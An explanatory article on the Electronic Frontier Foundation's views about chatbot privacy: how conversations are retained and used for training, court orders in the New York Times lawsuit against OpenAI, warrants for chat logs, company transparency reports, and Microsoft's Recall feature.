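# The Electronic Frontier Foundation on chatbot privacy and personal data in AI systems

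## How chatbot conversations are stored, reused and deleted

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a US non-profit that defends civil liberties in digital technology. Founded in 1990, it brings court cases, lobbies lawmakers and publishes guides on avoiding surveillance. Part of its recent work concerns AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each exchange with a chatbot leaves a chat log, a stored record of what the user typed and what the chatbot answered. EFF argues that companies keep too much of this material and that courts and police can obtain it too easily.

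In *AI Chatbot Companies Should Protect Your Conversations From Bulk Surveillance* (2025), EFF likens a chat thread to a handwritten diary, giving examples of prompts about obtaining abortion pills, staying safe at a protest and escaping an abusive relationship. An earlier post, *Copyright Cases Should Not Threaten Chatbot Users' Privacy* (2025), argues that even chats that look harmless individually, such as those about holiday plans, daily habits and Dungeons & Dragons games, together form a portrait of a person's life. The post puts ChatGPT's traffic at more than a billion messages a day, often on personal matters, and says tens of millions of Americans use it for medical and financial information. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain why a conversation can reveal more than a form or a search box. A record may show that someone has HIV,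 while a chat in which that person asks for help may also show that they caught it by injecting drugs.

### The path of a prompt

ChatGPT, like most AI tools, relies on cloud processing. When someone asks it about a worrying symptom, the question leaves their phone or laptop, a model on the company's servers produces the answer, and the company can keep both. One copy goes into the account history so the user can return to the conversation. The service may also extract details for its "memory", a store of facts about the user that shapes later answers. Chatbots can store such details as embeddings, strings of numbers that a computer compares for relevance. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that personal information in this form is hard to delete.

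People may also read what a user types. EFF's guide *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, last reviewed in August 2026, says most AI companies use human reviewers to check the model's output for accuracy. Google tells Gemini users not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see. When King and colleagues examined its policies, Google kept reviewed chats for three years, detached from the user's account. A detached chat still contains whatever the user wrote about themselves. King and colleagues cite Business Insider reporting in which contractors who read chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying details. The reporters identified at least one person from chats they obtained.

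A chatbot company may also add a conversation to the text it uses to train a later model. A user's question about a symptom may then be stored in several places, and deleting it from the account history does not by itself delete it from the others.

On-device processing avoids most of this. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run a model on the user's own computer, which tends to protect privacy best, according to EFF's guide, though it takes some technical skill and a reasonably modern machine. A local model that can search the web or call other software may still leak data. Apple's Siri and Gemini on Google's Pixel phones are hybrids, which handle what they can on the device and send harder requests to a server. EFF suggests testing such features by disconnecting from the internet and seeing whether they still work. Passing the test shows that a feature can run locally, but a hybrid may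 still send some requests to a server once the connection is back.

### What "temporary" and "deleted" mean

Retention is how long a company keeps a user's data, including after the user deletes it. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), a chat deleted from an ordinary ChatGPT account disappears from the account immediately and from the company's systems within 30 days, unless OpenAI must keep it for legal or security reasons. News Plaintiffs (2026), the newspapers and other publishers suing OpenAI, quote a company lawyer who told the court in May 2026 that even material marked for deletion stays for those 30 days "so that we can go back".

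Temporary or incognito modes work similarly. They keep a chat out of the visible history and out of training, but the company still holds a copy for a while. EFF's guide gives 72 hours for Gemini and 30 days for ChatGPT and Claude. King and colleagues found the same periods for Google and OpenAI in 2025, about a year earlier. By these figures, a temporary chat in ChatGPT can last as long as an ordinary one that the user deletes straight away. EFF advises users not to think of either chat as private while a copy remains online.

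People easily confuse three protections: opting out of training, deleting a chat, and using a service whose operator cannot read chats. Opting out stops the company from training future models on a chat, but the chat stays in the history and the company can still read it. Deleting a chat starts the retention period but does not change a model already trained on it. Services whose operators cannot read chats are much rarer, and no privacy setting in an ordinary account provides this protection. The text has to stay on the device, or the operator has to block its own access, as the firm Tinfoil aims to do by running models inside secure hardware.

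Training is the hardest step for a user to reverse. A model learns by adjusting a vast set of numbers in response to all its training text, so no file inside it corresponds to one person's conversation. King and colleagues call it practically impossible to isolate the effect of any single piece of training data. Yet models do sometimes memorise text and repeat it. King and colleagues cite 2023 research in which attackers got past companies' safeguards against extracting memorised text, and OpenAI later installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing books and news articles. It is less clear how far this applies to chats. Repetition makes memorising more likely, and a popular article may appear in the training data many times, while a private conversation probably appears once. EFF warns only that someone could recover a user's data from a trained model "in some select cases".

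### Six developers' privacy policies

King and colleagues, a team at Stanford University, set out to establish what companies tell users about all this. They collected 28 documents from six US developers: privacy policies as of May 2025, the subsidiary policies linked from them, and help pages that a user could reach from the chat window. They coded the documents by hand against a scheme drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, with a second team member checking each one. They deliberately kept language models out of the analysis. The main results, including a change that Anthropic made after May 2025, were these:

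| Developer | Trains on consumer chats by default | Way to opt out | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently yes | Not specified | Some or all chats indefinitely |
| Anthropic | Yes, since September 2025 | Yes | 30 days after opting out of training, otherwise five years |
| Google | Yes | Unclear | 18 months by default, three years for reviewed chats |
| Meta | Yes | No clear route | Indefinitely |
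| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Not indefinitely |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Some or all chats indefinitely |

Amazon's written policies don't mention training, and the researchers inferred its practice from a notice in the chat window. They count Amazon among the six companies that train on chats by default in their text, but mark it "Not Specified" in their summary table. They also report no clear way to opt out at Google in the text, but list one in the table. Despite these inconsistencies, consumers who change no settings should expect the company to train on their conversations, while business customers' conversations are typically excluded by default. Only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and similar identifiers from chats before training.

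The study measures what companies disclose, so it cannot show what happens on their servers, and some companies may filter personal data without mentioning it. This limitation matters less to users than it might seem, because they have only the policies to rely on. To learn about OpenAI's practices alone, a user would have to read six documents.

The largest policy change during the study's period was at Anthropic, which until September 2025 trained on chats only if users agreed and now does so unless they refuse. Advertising is a newer use of chats. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared five providers and found one that personalises advertisements by default and draws on past chats to choose them if the user has memory switched on. All five promise not to sell user data. Christakis accepts those promises as genuine but finds that the companies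 say too little about the outside contractors who handle conversations for them.

### The order to keep deleted chats

In 2025 a lawsuit forced OpenAI to keep chats that its deletion rule would have removed. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they copied millions of its articles to build their models, and other publishers later joined. The case partly concerns whether ChatGPT gives readers the publishers' text, so chat logs are evidence. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats* (2025) explains that the publishers also wanted deleted chats because those might show people using ChatGPT to read paywalled articles.

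In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence, refused a request to preserve everything and asked OpenAI whether it could instead set aside the chats that users had deleted, or anonymise them. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws and regulations". But on 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) required the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law called for deletion. The two-page order gives two reasons: OpenAI had still not said whether it would keep such chats without a court order, and the publishers' latest letter suggested that there were a great many.

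The order covered users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with most developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API). It excluded the Enterprise and Edu versions, and it did not affect customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores their text.

EFF criticized the order in June 2025. It pointed out that nineteen US states and the European Union give people a right to delete their personal data, and that the court had suspended that right for millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. EFF accepts that courts often order parties to preserve evidence, but it argued that this order was too broad. It also rejected as false and unsupported the theory that people who delete chats are probably copyright infringers hiding evidence.

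Wang's written order does not mention that theory, so EFF's account of the court's reasons is incomplete. But the theory did matter when District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order three days after EFF's post. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright. That inference is a reason to examine deleted chats, but it does not establish that they contain more infringement than others. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the chats were kept to find out whether they did.

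The right to delete is also weaker than EFF's post suggests. Privacy laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, make exceptions for legal demands. Stanford CIS's *Should you delete your ChatGPT history?* quotes Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, as saying that such orders are common and that OpenAI's terms of service already allowed for one.

EFF has the stronger argument about the order's breadth, as the way the order ended helps to show. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended the general duty to preserve chats as of 26 September. After that, OpenAI had to preserve new logs only from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had named, many of which had names like those of news sites. A narrower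 order was therefore workable, at least by the autumn, although by then the publishers already had four and a half months of preserved chats to draw on. OpenAI must keep those chats, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, so a chat that an American deleted in June 2025 may still be on its servers. OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can open the preserved chats.

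In their July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI kept deleting chat logs while under a court order to preserve them, and they ask the court to punish the company. OpenAI rejects the accusations, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). While the order was in force, OpenAI said on its website that it had to keep users' deleted chats, but users had no way to check whether it did.

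### Twenty million logs, and 88 million more

The publishers also wanted to examine the chats that OpenAI had kept in the normal way. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, in May 2025. They later asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024, and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over the full 20 million, and in November 2025 Wang ordered it to do so.

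OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the 20 million chats had nothing to do with the publishers' claims. It offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In a letter to the court that Willison (2025) reproduces, the company compared the order to letting people who sue Google dig through the email of tens of millions of Gmail users. News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext.

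Wang rejected the narrower search. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), she reasoned that unrelated chats could still bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The publishers' experts wanted to measure how often people ask ChatGPT about news, so they also needed chats about other subjects. She found that three things protected users sufficiently: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a standing order that limits who may see the evidence and how they may use it. Stein affirmed her rulings on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.

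This disclosure seems to pose little danger to the people in the sample. King and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully anonymise chat data, but the readers here are lawyers and experts who are bound by a confidentiality order and have little reason to look for names. The redactions were also disputed. OpenAI's first version, in December 2025, had 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per chat by Wang's count, and she called the data unusable. A version with fewer redactions followed in January.

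OpenAI's warning about precedent has proved more accurate. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs. That brought the total to 108 million within months of the first order. The 88 million logs appear to be two collections that the News Plaintiffs' motion describes, of 78 million and 10 million chats. OpenAI had assembled the larger one by June 2023, during an internal project on ChatGPT's tendency to repeat copyrighted text. Few users can have known that their conversations might be copied into such a research set. In a separate lawsuit, Anthropic agreed to produce five million conversations.

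The publishers now want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs and to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of others. Wang responded in July by asking both sides for a timetable, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting in early November for a ruling on whether the main claims need a trial.

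### The case for collecting less

Some lawyers have little sympathy for OpenAI. "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data," Ryan Kriger, a former Federal Trade Commission attorney, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025). Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, thought the company's protest made sense as public relations but not as law. Stein's ruling gives Kriger's point some legal support, because Stein treated OpenAI's practice of keeping chats as part of the reason for disclosing them. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretaps, and Stein answered that users have a weaker privacy interest in chats that they voluntarily gave to the company and that it "retains in the normal course of its business".

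In its June 2025 post, EFF blamed the court and did not raise this point, but its broader position agrees with Kriger's. In December it wrote that if a company stores a lot of data about its users, police and private litigants will eventually demand it. In its policy statement on AI and privacy, EFF asks lawmakers to limit what AI companies collect, use, retain and disclose, including training data. This is data minimisation, the rule that a company collects, uses and keeps only the personal data its service needs. EFF wants the rule written into law, so users would not have to depend on OpenAI's restraint or a judge's view of relevance.

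The lawsuit also shows that such a rule would have to limit what companies keep. A promise to delete within 30 days did not help in May 2025, because the order applied to precisely the chats that OpenAI was about to delete. Only text that the company had never stored stayed out of reach. A short default retention period from the start would have removed most of the chats from before the Times sued in December 2023. It would have done little for later ones, since a company facing a lawsuit has to stop destroying evidence. Short retention would also have made the service less useful to the many users who want to reopen last month's conversation or have the chatbot remember what they said about their health, because a service can offer that only if somebody keeps the record. A user who keeps it on their own machine avoids handing it to OpenAI, but has to run the model there too.

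## Police access to chat logs and EFF's case for a warrant

Prosecutors in the United States have begun to use chat logs as evidence. Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, reports that The Washington Post found at least 12 such cases over two years. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) gives examples from investigations of arson, fraud, vandalism and child exploitation. Police sometimes find the chats on a suspect's phone. In one vandalism case, the suspect gave officers the passcode, and they found questions to ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. EFF's argument is about cases where police get the log from the chatbot company instead.

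### The comparison with letters and email

In its December 2025 post, EFF argues that chatbot prompts, which can be as personal as diary entries, are private communications like letters, emails or search queries. It says users reasonably expect them to stay private even though a company stores them. EFF therefore argues that the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, requires the government to get a warrant for them. To get one, the government must show a judge probable cause, roughly a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime, and the warrant must specify what officers may search. EFF presents this protection as settled law, saying it "already exists", and adds that without it people would hold back from using chatbots to learn or to seek help.

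The comparison with email rests mainly on *United States v. Warshak* (2010). The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored with a commercial provider and that the government needs a warrant to obtain them. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) argues that the same reasoning covers prompts, because a prompt is also text that someone wrote and entrusted to a company. But *Warshak* binds only the courts of one region.

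The government usually responds with the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers, reasoning that a bank's customer takes the risk that the bank will pass the records on. Applied literally, the doctrine would leave chat logs unprotected, because users send every prompt to a company.

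In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to the location records that phone companies collect from cell towers. Those records reveal far more about a person's life than cheques do. People also do not share them in the ordinary sense, because phones generate them automatically and modern life requires a phone. The Court called its decision narrow, and lower courts have struggled to decide what else it protects.

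A statute may require a warrant even where the Constitution does not. The Stored Communications Act sets out what the government needs for each kind of data, from a subpoena for basic account details to a warrant for the content of messages. Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and answers are content. For more than 20 years, courts have treated exchanges between a user and a website as electronic communications, even though the other party is a computer. Privacy lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* broadly agreed, but warned that the Act's dated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise. The Act does not exclude evidence that police obtain in breach of it, so a defendant who wants a chat log thrown out has to rely on the Fourth Amendment.

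### How settled the law is

EFF overstated its case in December 2025. As of May 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no federal decision on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chat histories. EFF also listed search queries among the communications that the Fourth Amendment has protected "for over a century", but courts disagree about those. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points to *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches. Colorado's highest court had ruled the other way in *People v. Seymour* (2023), but it relied on the state's constitution.

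EFF's position became much stronger on 29 June 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States*, by six votes to three, that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's Location History records, even if the records cover only two hours and a company holds them. Location History was a Google service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes. Police looking for a man who had robbed a credit union in Virginia searched it using a geofence warrant, an order for data about every phone near a certain place at a certain time. EFF had joined a brief in the case.

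Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion compared Location History to a personal journal and to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. People do not give up their privacy, she wrote, "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". EFF expects the ruling to have broad implications for data from other apps. A chat log resembles a journal more closely than location data does, because people write down what they are thinking in it.

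Still, the case was about location, and the opinion mentioned emails only as a comparison, without ruling on them. Prosecutors could also argue that chats are different. Kagan reasoned that Google's users had not shared their movements in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use them. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a symptom does want OpenAI's system to use the question to produce an answer. This argument seems weak, because people who send email through Gmail also need Google's computers to process the text and do not expect to lose their privacy as a result. Most courts will probably extend *Chatrie* to chats, though many lower courts read *Carpenter* narrowly and some may do the same with *Chatrie*. Two weeks after the decision, Suarez and Mieczkowski wrote that the case for requiring a warrant was strong but the law was unsettled.

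Federal agents already tend to get warrants for chats. Pfefferkorn mentions one that the FBI served on xAI for a known suspect's conversations with its chatbot, Grok. But the warrant rule covers the content of chats, and police can learn a good deal from other data. OpenAI needs only a subpoena to disclose a user's name, email address and payment information. EFF's guide to AI tools warns that police often obtain data by subpoena or warrant. That describes the situation better than the December post, which says the government needs a warrant to make a company hand over "your data".

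### Legal privilege and *Heppner*

*United States v. Heppner* (2026) concerned whether a criminal defendant's conversations with Claude were privileged, not whether police need a warrant for chat logs, so it did not reject EFF's argument. Judge Jed Rakoff, who sits in a federal court in Manhattan, issued the ruling in February. According to justnice's *Your AI Chats Can Be Used Against You*, he found that attorney-client privilege did not cover the conversations because Claude is not a lawyer and the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality. He also found that the work-product doctrine, which shields material prepared for a lawsuit, did not cover them. RoboRhythms' *Federal Courts Just Made Your AI Chats Court Evidence* reports that he also said sharing such chats with a lawyer afterwards does not make them privileged.

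Privilege limits what evidence prosecutors may use, while the Fourth Amendment limits how they may get it. For example, police normally need a warrant to search a house for a diary, even though no privilege covers an ordinary diary. *Heppner* therefore left open whether police need a warrant to get a user's chats from Anthropic. Prosecutors may still cite Rakoff's remark about confidentiality when that question comes up, because it closely resembles the Fourth Amendment test.

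The law on privilege is still developing. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan applied the work-product doctrine to protect a woman who had used ChatGPT to draft filings in her own employment case. He regarded the chatbot as a tool, not a person to whom she had disclosed her thinking. In June 2026 another Manhattan judge refused to block a warrant to OpenAI for the records of a man named Kim, who faces securities-fraud charges. Kim said the search would expose his defence, but the judge left him free to claim privilege over particular chats later.

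### Searching for whoever typed a phrase

An ordinary warrant seeks a suspect's data, while a reverse warrant requires a company to search many people's data for anyone who matches a clue. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) gives the example of an order to Google for everyone who looked up a street address where a fire broke out. The order might identify the arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza. EFF worries about similar searches for a politician's name, and the same method could identify everyone who asked a chatbot about abortion pills.

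Homeland Security agents used the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data to look for one person based on the content of their chats. The agents were trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator had told an undercover agent about some exchanges with ChatGPT, including a question about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and shared the answers. In September 2025 the agents obtained the warrant, which required OpenAI to find the account with those exchanges and disclose the user's name, login details and internet addresses. OpenAI returned a spreadsheet of data, and the government has since arrested a suspect.

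The Congressional Research Service says this may have been the first federal reverse chatbot warrant. Pfefferkorn also uses that label but considers the warrant properly limited, as does EFF lawyer Jen Lynch. The agents had evidence against the person who wrote the prompt, and a false match was very unlikely because the warrant also described two long answers from ChatGPT. The case matters more for what it revealed about OpenAI's systems, because if the company can find one account from a prompt, it can probably list every account that sent a given prompt.

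*Chatrie* did not decide whether a warrant for such a list would be valid. The Court sent the question of the geofence warrant's validity back to the lower court. Under that warrant, Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 people who had been within 150 metres of the credit union, then more data on nine of them, and finally the names of three. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a separate opinion, would have found at least the second and third steps unconstitutional, because the police chose whom to examine further without returning to a judge. Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had held in 2024 that geofence warrants are always unconstitutional.

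Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, describe a more permissive standard that Justice Brett Kavanaugh raised at the hearing. Police would need probable cause to think that everyone inside the geofence was either a suspect or a witness. This would be hard to show for prompts, because a stranger who typed the same question as a suspect has usually witnessed nothing, whereas a bystander near a robbery may have seen something. Searching prompts also reveals what people read and think about, so users could object under the First Amendment. The Colorado court in *Seymour* required special precision in warrants for search histories on First Amendment grounds.

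Winning such an argument may not help the person whose data police obtained. Courts generally admit evidence if officers relied in good faith on a warrant that a judge later finds defective. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that Chatrie himself will lose because of this good-faith exception. It therefore matters a lot whether the company resists before handing over any data. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. It eventually moved Location History onto users' devices, where it could no longer search the data for police.

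### Three promises from AI companies

EFF asks AI companies to promise to fight bulk orders in court, tell users about a demand before complying with it, and regularly publish how many demands they receive, including how many are bulk orders.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each made only part of the first promise. OpenAI's policy on government requests, which took effect in January (OpenAI, 2026), requires a demand to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". An order for everyone who typed a common phrase would not meet that requirement, but OpenAI does not commit to fighting such an order in court. It had the same requirement in 2025 when it complied with the Sherlock Holmes warrant, so it apparently accepts a distinctive prompt as a way to identify an account. Anthropic says in its report on requests from the second half of 2025 that it challenges or rejects those that are too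 broad or vague. That should include most bulk orders, but Anthropic does not promise to fight them in court either.

OpenAI comes close to keeping the second promise. It notifies users before disclosing their data unless the law forbids it, there is an emergency, or notice would be counterproductive, such as when an account has been hacked. When a gag order expires, it tells the user. Anthropic also notifies users, with similar exceptions, but does not specify in its report that the notice comes before disclosure. Gag orders leave a serious gap in both policies, because users cannot contest a warrant they do not know about. EFF's promise would not close that gap unless companies also challenged the orders.

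Both companies publish counts of the requests they receive. "Account data" in this table means information such as names and payment details, and "content" means prompts, answers and files:

| Company and period | Account data | Content | Emergency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
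| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for user content rose elevenfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, but remain few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of 75 content requests and 146 of 224 requests for account data. Anthropic disclosed data for both of its content requests and seven of its 20 other requests. These totals exclude secret national-security demands, which OpenAI reports only as a range, from 0 to 249 for that half-year.

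Neither company gives a separate figure for bulk orders, and the other figures don't show how often the companies receive them. OpenAI's 62 content disclosures covered 84 accounts, so it was not handing over thousands of people's chats. But a reverse warrant can make a company search everyone's data and disclose very little of it. In *Chatrie*, Google had to search the records of hundreds of millions of users, and police ended up with three names. In a table like OpenAI's, that could appear as one request affecting a handful of accounts.

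### Disclosures that need no warrant

A warrant rule limits what the government can force a company to disclose. It does not apply when a company contacts the police on its own initiative, because the Fourth Amendment applies to private parties only when they act for the government. The Supreme Court also noted in *Chatrie* that police may still search without a warrant, even with a geofence, when the need is urgent enough.

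OpenAI and Anthropic allow disclosure without legal process when they believe it is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. OpenAI requires the police to explain why they have no time to get a warrant and how the data would help. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to one of ten emergency requests. This suggests that it does not approve them automatically, although it may have had no relevant data in some cases.

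Companies also report users without being asked. According to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), OpenAI's staff review some conversations and may refer threats of imminent harm to the police. The company does not disclose how often it makes these referrals. Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests for user data in the same period.

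The safety argument for such referrals is that police cannot seek a warrant for someone they have never heard of, and only the chatbot company may have seen a threat. OpenAI considered reporting a woman in British Columbia months before she committed a mass shooting, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026), and now faces questions about whether it should have done more. The company is also being sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

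Such lawsuits give companies a reason to report more people, including some who are writing fiction or venting anger. No judge checks a report before the police receive it. EFF's warning that people will stop asking for help if they fear surveillance applies here too, perhaps most of all to people with violent or suicidal thoughts. A narrow exception for specific, imminent threats to life is easier to defend than a general practice of reporting suspicious conversations, but outsiders cannot tell which a company follows unless it publishes its criteria and results.

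EFF's December post does not discuss emergency disclosures or referrals. The reports it asks for would count only legal demands, so a company could keep all three promises without revealing how many users it had reported to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI already publishes such a figure for child-abuse material and could do the same for threats of violence.

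## AI features that read screens, messages and apps

AI features built into phones and computers can read text that nobody meant for an AI, such as a friend's message or a bank statement open on the screen. EFF has examined how these features handle encrypted messages on phones. It has said much less about the most controversial of them, a Windows feature called Recall.

### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 as a kind of photographic memory for Windows 11. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds if the screen has changed, and software on the PC extracts the text and makes it searchable. Someone who looked at a sofa online can type "sofa" to find the page again. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, Windows sets aside 25 to 150 gigabytes for the screenshots, depending on the size of the disk. Unless someone sets a time limit, Windows deletes the oldest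 screenshots only when that space is full.

Cooper Quintin, a technologist at EFF, told GZERO Media (2024) that Recall would create a "treasure trove of sensitive information for law enforcement, spies, or hackers". He hoped users would have to opt in. EFF has otherwise published little about Recall.

Microsoft replied to such criticism that the data stays on the PC, and it says it cannot view the screenshots. If that is true, police could not get them by serving a warrant on Microsoft and would need the computer and a way to unlock it. ChatGPT logs, by contrast, can be obtained with a warrant served on OpenAI. Local storage gives less protection against spies and hackers, who can attack the PC directly.

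The first version of Recall made such an attack easy. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who had worked at Microsoft, found that it kept its database in plain text. Willison's *1st June 2024* (2024) pointed out that malware could collect a huge amount of valuable information from a single file. Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) describes stealing and reading the database as "trivially easy". Microsoft pulled the feature that June, before its general release.

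Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the redesign. Recall now stays off unless the user turns it on, and the user can remove it. Windows encrypts the screenshots and the search index, and the keys work only inside an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the PC's administrator cannot read. To open Recall, the user must sign in with Windows Hello, which checks a face or fingerprint and accepts a PIN as a fallback. A filter, on by default, is supposed to skip screens that show passwords, national ID numbers or credit card numbers.

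These changes met Quintin's hope for an opt-in and fixed the plain-text database. The filter has worked less well. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* reports that it blocked the payment pages of two online shops, but that Recall still captured a card number typed into Notepad beside the words "Capital One Visa" and a Social Security number in a loan application. The Register's *Tested* (2025) reports better results from a later version, which hid Chrome's password manager and most Social Security numbers. That version still captured a list of passwords that lacked the word "password", and a passport photo that another window partly covered.

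The tests show that the filter depends heavily on context, such as a label beside a number. The filter also covers only certain kinds of data. Recall saved the screen with the reporter's bank balance, and nothing in the filter's design would make it skip a page about an illness. Both tests were informal and looked for failures, so they do not measure how often the filter fails in ordinary use.

The PIN is another weak point. The Register used remote-desktop software to open a laptop's whole Recall history from a second computer, entering the PIN when Windows prompted for a face scan. An abusive partner who knows the PIN could open the history on the laptop itself and see which support services someone had looked up. The makers of the Brave browser raised this danger in July 2025, when they blocked Recall by marking every tab as private, because Recall does not save private browsing.

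In 2026 Alexander Hagenah, a Swiss security specialist, found a way around Windows Recall's encryption. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* (2026) describes his method, which copies screenshots from memory after Windows has decrypted them for display and needs no administrator rights. Hagenah wrote that the enclave itself is strong but the protection around it is weak.

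Microsoft denies that this is a vulnerability. Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* sides with the company because a program running under a user's account can generally reach what that user can. Windows does work this way, but in 2024 Microsoft said that Recall's design would restrict malware that tries to "ride along" when a user signs in, and Hagenah's tool does something very similar. An infected PC with Recall may also expose months of things its owner only glanced at, in addition to the files they chose to keep.

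Recall reached the general public in April 2025, but only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip designed for AI. A year later, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it. Microsoft labels it a preview and removes it by default from computers that employers manage. Reports in January 2026 said the company was rethinking the feature.

Microsoft has since tested an app called Context Vault, which saves only the files, web pages and other items that a user picks. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, notes that Microsoft has not confirmed that it will release the app or replace Recall with it. The app would collect far less than Recall, but the test version can use AI models in the cloud, so some of what it collects may leave the PC.

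### A Signal message on someone else's PC

Recall can also affect people who have never used it. Suppose Ana sends Ben a message on Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messaging app, asking him to drive her to a clinic. Ben reads it on a PC that runs Recall. Without any special protection, the message now exists in these places:

| Where the copy is | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Ana's phone | Ana, or anyone who unlocks her phone |
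| Signal's servers, on the way to Ben | Nobody, because Signal has no key |
| The Signal app on Ben's PC | Ben, or anyone who can open the app |
| Recall's screenshot and search index on Ben's PC | Ben, anyone with his PIN, or malware like Hagenah's tool |

End-to-end encryption protects the message between the two devices. Signal has to decrypt it on Ben's PC so that he can read it, and Recall then takes a screenshot of the decrypted text. Windows encrypts the screenshot, but with keys tied to Ben's account. Ana may not know that this copy exists and cannot delete it. If she had set the message to disappear, it would vanish from Signal but remain in the screenshot. The security firm Kaspersky makes the same point about view-once photos in *Should you disable Microsoft Recall in 2025?* (2025), noting that they are preserved if even one participant has Recall.

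Ben could always have taken a screenshot himself. With Recall, one decision he makes when he sets up the PC applies to everyone who writes to him.

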